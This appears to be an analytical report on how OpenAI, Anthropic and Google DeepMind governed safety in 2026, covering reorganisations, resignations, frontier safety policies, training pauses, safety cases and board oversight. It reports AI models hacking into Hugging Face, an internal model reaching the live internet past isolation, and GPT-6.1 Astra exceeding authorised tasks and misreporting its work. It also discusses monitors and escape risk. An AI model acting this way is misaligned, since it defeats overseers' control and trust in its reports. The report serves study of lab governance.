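In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave the reasons in a memo. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He also said publicly that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

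Chen's argument is good as far as access goes. If a lab releases a new model every few weeks, a team that first sees each model near the end of development can do little more than write up the results. But the new structure also makes one executive responsible for both safety and research, and she can settle a disagreement between the two before anyone above her hears of it. If a separate head of safety reported to the chief executive, the same disagreement would probably reach the top of the company. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

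The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report to Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), saying it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff now handle these subjects separately, so they mostly disagree about whether that still counts as a team.

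It matters more whether anyone looks at the dangers together. The models that broke into Hugging Face were skilled at hacking and prone to getting round their restrictions. A cyber specialist could correctly rate the skill, and an alignment specialist the tendency, without either seeing how dangerous the combination was. Under OpenAI's arrangement, Jain or Glaese has to connect the two findings, and each has many other things to do.

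The best evidence for the new structure came in September. OpenAI cancelled an important release, GPT-6.1 Astra, after Jain, a safety leader working under research, reportedly said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. But this was two months after a very public failure, when releasing a deceptive model would have been unusually embarrassing. The structure would face a harder test if a model did similarly badly in a quiet year, with a rival about to launch.

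### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind has kept a separate team for long-term safety work in the same department as product safety. In August 2024 its AGI safety and alignment team said it was part of a larger organisation led by Anca Dragan, which also included the group doing safety training for the then-current Gemini models. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the team's executive sponsor. Dragan could therefore move a method from research into Gemini without negotiating with another department. The danger is that researchers end up spending their time meeting Gemini deadlines, but the team seems to have chosen its own direction, at least in interpretability.

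The company also has two central review bodies, which it described in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks projects against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council recommends safety measures for the most powerful systems. The chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, so it had some distance from the people training models. Legg led the AGI Safety Council. He sponsored the safety team, so he would have understood its evidence well, but he was not an outside check on it.

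In January 2024, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger announced an alignment stress-testing team at the company, whose job was to show how Anthropic's own alignment methods and evaluations could fail. Such a team succeeds when it finds a fault, which protects it from the usual pressure to report good news. Anthropic has since put Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in charge of overseeing its frontier safety policy. Like Glaese at OpenAI, he has to weigh safety against research he shares responsibility for.

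The differences between the three labs are therefore smaller than their reputations suggest. Each has also lost some of its critics. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported a group of safety resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic in February, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also mentions safety resignations at Google.

### What people say when they leave

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is directly relevant to Chen's plan because Robinson's job, overseeing the safety reports for launches, was already close to the product. He also helped draft the company's frontier safety policy. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that he considered staying to fight for big changes in staffing and culture, but said that he and his colleagues were always too busy with current projects. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought changing the company from inside was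 next to impossible at that pace. Because his team worked so close to launches, it was busy with each one and had almost no time to question how OpenAI ran them.

Robinson blames a culture of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. In passages quoted by Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he writes that their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He concludes that stronger incentives would have to come from outside the companies. His account of the workload is stronger evidence than his view of the culture. He experienced the workload himself, and OpenAI could disprove his account by showing how much time his team had between launches.

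Jacob Coxon gave a broader warning when he left Anthropic in September 2026, in a post on X that drew more than 100 million views. He had worked on pretraining rather than safety, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that senior staff expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. But he told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

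So Coxon's resignation is better evidence for a prediction than for misconduct, and his comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is more useful here. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces posts in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, moving safety researchers closer to the people who train models could help more people at OpenAI understand the risks, but it would change little at Anthropic, where the people training models already understand them and go ahead anyway.

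Money complicates these accounts, though less than one might expect. Coxon quit two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (The Standard, 2026) reports that he still had shares in OpenAI and promised in November to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. The slowdown he wants would probably make those shares worth less. Robinson hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own. Some people have alleged that public resignations are part of a coordinated campaign, which those accused deny. Even a coordinated statement can be true, so it seems better to check these people's claims than to guess their motives.

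### Who leaves and who stays

People who leave a lab are not a representative sample of those who work there. Here is an example with invented numbers. A lab has 100 safety researchers, and 20 of them think it is careless. In one year, 30% of these critics resign, compared with 5% of the others. That makes 6 critics and 4 others, so critics are 60% of the people who leave but only 20% of the staff. If half of the departing critics speak publicly and a tenth of the others do, the critics' share of public statements is

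(6 × 0.5) ÷ (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1) = 88%

Someone who follows the news would think that nearly everyone on the inside is alarmed. The people who remain are a biased sample too. If people keep leaving at the same rates for three years and the lab hires nobody, critics fall from 20% of the staff to about 9%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the lab is no safer. A chief executive who says the current team is happy may be describing the effect of earlier resignations. Current employees also have unvested shares and have to get along with their managers.

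For that reason, a warning from someone who still works at a lab deserves particular attention. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned, key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Employees had also signed an open letter in July asking for a slower pace. These people had more to lose than Coxon did. But they evidently thought they could do more good by staying, which suggests they saw Anthropic as better than the alternatives, or at least open to persuasion.

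*The Atlantic*'s 2025 article drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, so it covers more people than resignation letters do. But these people were all willing to talk to a reporter, and the article was a history of OpenAI's leadership, not a survey, so we can't use it to estimate what share of safety staff think their work makes a difference.

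A board could hire an outside firm to survey staff anonymously. The firm should include people who left in the past two years, report safety staff's answers separately from everyone else's, and state how many people declined to answer. The questions should be about events more than feelings. "Has anyone asked you to shorten or drop a test in the past six months?" is better than "Do you feel that the company takes safety seriously?", because people with different opinions of the company can still agree on whether a test took place.

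### Delivering bad news

Whatever the company's structure, safety researchers need access to the newest model, including the version without safeguards where that matters, and enough time to test it for faults. Shorter release cycles reduce that time, even if nobody intends to keep the researchers out. A lab can protect it by setting a minimum number of days between giving safety staff the final model and deciding whether to release it, and by telling the board each time it makes an exception.

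A safety researcher also needs to be able to publish. Brundage gave up a senior job partly to be free to do so, and safety researchers at Google DeepMind told Finke that they found it harder than others did to get permission. To its credit, Google DeepMind let Smith and colleagues publish results that counted against their own team's favourite method, though these reflected badly on a research programme and not on a product on sale. A lab has good reasons to hold back a paper that would help an attacker, or to delay one until it has fixed the fault the paper describes. It could still publish by default after, say, 90 days, unless a named executive objects in writing. Safety staff would then know who had stopped a paper and why.

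Promotion is harder for outsiders to observe and may matter more than either. If managers promote people for contributing to launches, a researcher who delays one harms her own career and her teammates'. Without hiding anything, she can respond to that pressure by choosing a less demanding test or describing a worrying result as inconclusive. One remedy is to let her sit with the training team while a safety manager outside that team decides her pay, as many banks do with the risk officers who sit beside their traders. The lab also has to reward thorough tests that find no fault, or researchers will have a motive to exaggerate.

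### Protection from retaliation

In May 2024, while Superalignment was breaking up, the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped these terms. On 4 June, 11 of its current and former employees and two people from other firms published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI that year, said the companies were acting "in a way that is really not in the public interest" (beSpacific, *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now*).

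The letter's signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles. California addressed part of the letter in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026.

| What the letter asked for | What California's law provides |
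|---|---|
| No agreements that stop staff criticising a company over risk | No rules or contracts that stop covered staff reporting serious dangers to the authorities or to managers |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous internal channel at the largest developers, with regular reports to directors |
| A culture of open criticism | Nothing specific |
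| No retaliation against people who go public after other channels fail | Nothing specific |

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably not be covered, although people who train models are often the first to notice that something is wrong. Unless the developer has broken the law's own rules, the danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Researchers who find a failure in an early, mild form, when a warning would be most useful, may therefore not know whether the law protects them.

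In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Kommersant reports that it accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. OpenAI may have been right to dismiss them, since a lab that is trying to improve its security can't let staff decide which secrets to share. But the dismissals may make their colleagues more careful about whom they talk to, even about matters that aren't secret. California's law would not settle the question in the researchers' favour, because a private safety organisation is not among the recipients it lists.

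OpenAI agreed in November to let several outside assessors work inside the company, which could give staff another way to raise concerns. One of them, Apollo Research, described terms that require its assessors to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them without prior approval, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for handling what they learn informally. Neither helps an employee who does not want her employer to know she has spoken. A lab could let any employee talk to an assessor in confidence about safety, and require the assessor to protect trade secrets.

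Employees also have some protection because they are hard to replace. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff objections have achieved a great deal for the effort involved, partly because companies fear losing people they need. This protection is strongest for well-known researchers with offers from other labs, and weakest for junior employees whose visas depend on their jobs. It will weaken if AI agents take over more of the research, since a lab that needs fewer people loses less when someone resigns.

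## Making training and release wait for safety evidence

Even a safety researcher with good access and a fair manager may see her lab release a model she warned about, unless the lab has decided beforehand which findings would stop a release. Frontier safety policies record such decisions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024.

### From a test result to a decision

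Each policy sets *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that would make severe harm much more likely. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the lab needs particular safeguards before the next step, which may be more training, use by its own staff or release to customers. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, labs typically test models during training and both before and after deployment. They try to bring out everything a model can do, because a model that fails only for lack of the right tools would look safer than it is. The policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards fall short.

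Anthropic followed this procedure in February 2025, when its safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, rivals were hurrying out their own models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Under the company's policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons needed stronger security and a block on dangerous answers. If Anthropic could not provide these at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the launch. Staff tested the model for almost a week, concluded that it was less capable than they had feared, and released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay painful. The danger here was misuse, but a lab can use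 the same steps for accidents.

A threshold helps only if the lab notices early enough that a model is approaching it. Safeguards take time to build, and models keep improving meanwhile, so the lab needs an alarm that goes off below the threshold:

alarm level = threshold ÷ 2^(time to build the safeguards ÷ time for the capability to double)

If the safeguards take two months to prepare and the capability doubles every four, the alarm should go off at about 71% of the threshold, or at 50% if they take four months. A lab with no such margin learns that it needs the safeguards only when the model already has the capability, and then has to stop work until they are ready. Something like this happened to OpenAI in August 2026.

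### How OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during its development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit severe, unknown software flaws or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets.

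In early August, OpenAI staff ran preliminary tests on Astra over several days and consulted outside experts. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its newly strengthened security requirements and began moving the rest into isolated environments, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026).

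OpenAI then monitored everything Astra did with tools. Some training and testing continued in environments that met the new standards, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting for upgrades on 18 August, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving jobs to those environments. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers could use the full cyber abilities.

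OpenAI restricted work because it could not show that Astra's cyber abilities were below the threshold. Miles Brundage had warned that the company would do the opposite and release a model whenever the evidence of danger was inconclusive. OpenAI also acted before Astra had caused any known harm, since Astra was not one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

But the rule left open what safeguards a Critical model needed. The 2025 framework told OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI halted part of the work and wrote new requirements for the rest. It could defend this by saying that those requirements were the missing safeguards, and that Astra was not yet officially Critical. Even so, it wrote them only when a model was already at or near the threshold. By 18 August it was also rewriting the whole framework, much of which dated from 2023,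 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A board can avoid this delay by asking, for each threshold that no model has reached, whether anyone has written the safeguards yet.

### Three policies compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025, under revision in August 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
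| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| What the lab must produce | Regular risk reports and dated public goals | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | A safety case before release, and before some large-scale internal use |
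| If rivals do less | Anthropic considers a delay only if it has a significant lead | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, on conditions | Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what others do |

OpenAI's framework is the most specific about when work must wait, but its tracked categories only partly cover accident risk. They measure what a model can do, while many accidents depend on what it tends to do. In 2025 OpenAI listed two such tendencies, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests, as research categories, for which it was still developing tests. Later that year, Google DeepMind went further by beginning to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down. Tendencies are harder to write into a rule than capabilities. A lab can test whether a model can write a working attack, but a model that behaves well in a test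 may do so only because it recognised the test.

Besides these policies, the labs write documents to comply with the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for California. thezvi takes this as proof that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if necessary. A lab may have a good reason to keep two documents, such as wanting to promise more than the law requires. But it can also weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document it wrote for regulators, so readers need to know which one contains a given promise.

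### When rivals do less

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind has a looser clause, in which it notes that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them.

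Such clauses make more sense for misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model refuses least. Once a rival has released an equally able model without protections, a careful lab's refusals prevent little harm. Accident risks add up instead. Suppose two labs each have a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, and neither accident affects the chance of the other. The chance of at least one is

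1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%

If one lab cuts its own chance of an accident to 1% and the other does nothing, the total chance falls to 5.95%. The first lab's precautions reduce the total almost as much as they would if its rival were careful too. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore almost never allow it to relax a safeguard against accidents.

A lab could still argue that if its precautions make it fall behind, less careful companies will lead the field. OpenAI's conditions don't allow for this argument, but Anthropic relied on it when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

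### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It had also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company probably could not achieve some of the security Anthropic had planned for later models without government help, and governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first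 version.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose dated goals are mostly about security and misuse, and with *risk reports*, which it publishes every few months. In each report, the company describes what its models can do, how they might cause severe harm and how well its safeguards work, and then assesses the remaining risk. Anthropic also separated the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

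Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, welcomed the greater openness but worried that danger might now rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. Even a badly drawn threshold forces managers to meet when it is crossed, whereas they can accept a report of slightly higher risk and continue as before.

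thezvi, who has read many of these reports, finds them enlightening and often embarrassing for the labs. He doubts, though, that anyone could specify a report that a company determined to game it would find difficult. In his view the reports are only as good as the lab's willingness to respect the spirit of the exercise. This seems right, and it means that risk reports work best at the labs that need them least.

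Anthropic's strongest argument for withdrawing its old promise is honesty. If its leaders would not have paused alone, the promise was giving lawmakers and employees a false sense of security, and it was better to withdraw it. But the condition that replaced it will rarely apply, because none of the leading American labs is far ahead of the others. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead and has a commercial reason to underestimate it.

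### Arguing that a system is safe

OpenAI's main addition in 2026 was the safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough. Engineers in other industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A capability threshold lets a lab continue until somebody finds a danger, whereas a safety case requires the lab to show why it is safe to continue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to deploy.

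thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that an outside team from Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI, and these show what such an argument looks like. The danger is that a model might covertly work against the company. Against this, OpenAI would claim that

- training has not given its models a reason to do so;
- demanding tests do not provoke them to do so;
- no model has tried it during internal use;
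- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Critics can challenge each claim separately. For example, Jakub Pachocki's admission that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide weakens the last claim. If the claims are separate, OpenAI also has to decide which ones it could do without and still go ahead.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run training, and investigations of misalignment incidents. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. New models lack the decades of failure data that engineers have for aircraft wings.

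In its account of the staged reviews on 18 November, OpenAI said it depends on different protections at each stage. During training, when staff know least about a model's alignment, they rely mainly on isolation and monitoring. They now run frontier training without live internet access. Once employees use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, so safety depends more on the model's own good behaviour and the controls built around it. A model that is safe enough to train may therefore be too dangerous to give to staff.

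OpenAI also uses software to enforce its safety paperwork. Its Control Room system gives every research job an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks for permission before producing any output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. Staff can stop a job within 35 seconds of deciding to, and if Control Room fails, frontier research stops until it is working again. This makes it much harder for a busy team to skip the safety review, but it can't ensure that the review is done well.

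### What the labs stopped in 2026

During 2026, AI agents at several labs went beyond what their developers had permitted. The labs stopped or delayed a lot of work in response.

| Response | Dates | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra restrictions | From 7 August | Internal work below new security standards |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release |
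| OpenAI's largest planned run | On hold until 28 August | One very large reinforcement learning run |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Several weeks, described 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 20 September to 1 October | One run, then all training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
| OpenAI's shelved model | Announced 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
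| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November to January, at least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model |
| Anthropic's 14-day bar | Applies to new models | Use of a new model for capability research |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The company used the pause to attack its own research environments to find weaknesses, and to extend its monitoring. It said the stricter security had required substantial engineering and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, but gave no figures. Help Net Security also describes a new rule that staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

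OpenAI's safety case for the training run affected by the September incident relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. A monitor raised an alert, but the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. That was five times as long as the August rule allowed.

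The reason for having several layers is that all of them must fail before harm follows:

chance of an uncontrolled escape = chance that isolation fails × chance that nobody stops the model in time once it has

If the first figure is 1 in 100 and the second is 1 in 10, both invented for illustration, the result is 1 in 1,000. If a broken automatic stop raises the second figure to 1 in 2, the result is 1 in 200. A safety case that contained only the first calculation would understate the risk fivefold, and nobody would know until they tested the automatic stop. OpenAI built Control Room to deal with this weakness, but its 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring model decides to stop a job. Most of the two and a half hours could have passed by then.

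OpenAI stopped the affected run and later stopped all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Before restarting, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and then attack the system further. They used teams of AI agents to look for ways out, and OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws that the agents found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports the company's figure of 11 days for the pause, counted from the incident. OpenAI disclosed the wider pause by 25 September, so it may have been as short as six days.

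The conditions for resuming training were good because they depended on evidence, but OpenAI itself decided that it had met them. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

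OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking, and in some tests misreported what it had done. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, and announced the cancellation one day before its annual developers' conference. The timing must have been embarrassing, but the commercial loss was limited. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (Israel National News) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and said others would follow soon.

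Saachi Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships. This suggests a lower bar for internal use. A lower bar is reasonable for misuse, because employees are fewer and better known than customers. It is harder to defend for accidents, because a model that exceeds its instructions may have access to more valuable things inside the lab than in a customer's chat window.

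### Rules and improvisation

The restrictions on Astra came closest to a response written beforehand, because a published threshold triggered them. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports Altman as saying that the August training pause also followed a commitment, which was to intervene when the capabilities of OpenAI's models began to outpace its ability to make them safe. That general commitment doesn't specify how to measure the gap, which training to stop or for how long, and managers appear to have settled all of this in August.

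The safety case partly worked in September, which was an improvement on August. It stated an assumption, and when that assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the run that depended on it, as it should have. OpenAI decided to extend the pause to other models only afterwards, although any run with the same network controls depended on the same assumption. It could change its procedure so that when an assumption fails, every job whose safety case includes it stops automatically.

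No published threshold required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Deception and exceeding instructions were not among the tracked categories in the 2025 framework, so OpenAI based the decision on a standard that outsiders could not see. It was probably a good decision. But if OpenAI later released a model that behaved equally badly, nobody outside the company could show that it had lowered its standard. OpenAI could publish the tests it used for GPT-6.1 Astra, the scores it required and the scores the model got.

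Anthropic's summer pauses look improvised as well. Its November delay followed a new standard. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. The February policy did not oblige it to delay, since by Amodei's own account no American lab has much of a lead. Supporters of the new policy can fairly point out that Anthropic delayed anyway, without a pledge. But when a delay is left to a lab's managers, they can decide against one next time, when sales may be worse.

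The 14-day bar is different because it concerns models that do not exist yet. A model could pass on its flaws to the models it helps build, so the bar gives staff two weeks to look for those flaws first. If a lab had a new internal model every eight weeks, its capability researchers would spend a quarter of their time working with the previous one. This would slow their work, and the effect would grow as models did more of the research. Two weeks may be too short to find a subtle fault, but the rule is simple enough that outsiders could check compliance from the lab's access records.

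Labs sometimes have to improvise. Nobody could have written a rule in 2023 for every incident of 2026, and a lab that did only what its policy required would have done less than these labs did. But most of the improvised responses followed public embarrassment or came while the whole industry was under scrutiny, and written rules matter most when that outside pressure is absent.

### Telling a real delay from a free one

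A delay costs a lab nothing if the work could not have started sooner. Its true length is

real delay = actual start date − earliest date on which the lab could otherwise have started

Suppose a lab announces that it will begin pretraining six weeks late, but the chips or the data would not have been ready for the first four weeks anyway. The real delay is two weeks, but outsiders see only the announced six. If a lab wants people to believe its announcement, it should give its board or an outside evaluator a dated training plan before it announces a pause.

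Someone also has to check how a lab uses its compute during a delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a delay after such a public statement would be egregious, and that somebody would probably reveal it. That offers some reassurance, but only against an outright lie. If Anthropic really had meant to start training its next generation of models in November, and then used the idle chips to strengthen its existing ones, there would be no lie to expose, even though the delay would have made the current models improve sooner.

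By Gan's reasoning about compute, a pause slows capabilities most if the lab gives the spare chips to safety research or to customers. Records of which jobs were assigned to which chips would show how the lab used them. These records would also help with a pause like OpenAI's in August, which covered some reinforcement learning but let smaller training runs continue.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's delay is genuine. The company moved staff from capability work at the same time, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Ortutay also reports METR's estimate, based on internal data and interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025. Anthropic will lose less than this because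 pretraining is only one source of progress.

The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement doesn't prove that investors expected the delay to cost nothing. They may have thought that an accident had become less likely, or that the laws Amodei proposed in the same essay would suit Anthropic. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, and prices often move sharply soon after a company goes public.

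It would be more informative to know what Anthropic needs to find before it starts. "Satisfied with its progress" could mean that a particular attack on its security no longer works and that a particular kind of deception has become rarer in tests, or only that its managers feel more confident. By January the chips will be ready but unused, and each further week of delay will cost more than it seemed to in November. If Anthropic wrote down the required results now, its board could compare them in January with what the researchers had found.

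## Who can overrule management: boards, trusts and outside evaluators

A written standard for the next training run helps only if someone other than the managers can enforce it. When managers want to train or release a model and the safety staff object, the outcome depends on who can stop the managers, what information that person can see, and who can remove that person. Removal matters because a director who could lose her seat for saying no has less power in practice than the rules give her.

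### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors seemed clearly able to overrule management. They had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them but giving almost no details.

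Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who would follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI collapsed, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

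The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. But it could not make engineers work for his successor, and it had not prepared an explanation they might accept. A law firm that investigated the crisis for the new board concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis was therefore an imperfect test of a safety veto, but it still shows why the power to dismiss a chief executive is a poor safeguard by itself. Directors will put up with many risky launches before they do something so drastic. They are more likely to use a power to stop a single launch without dismissing anyone.

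### OpenAI after the restructuring

In 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit gained the power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to free the business from the nonprofit's control. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the nonprofit said it would keep control. In October the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also held shares in OpenAI Group worth about $130 billion at the time.

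The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on certain conditions. When OpenAI Group's directors decide safety or security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

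A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. Management can reject its advice, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove. The committee can overrule such a rejection if it hears about the disagreement in time. It may ask management for reports, but it would be safer for every rejected recommendation to go to the committee automatically, with the group's own evidence attached.

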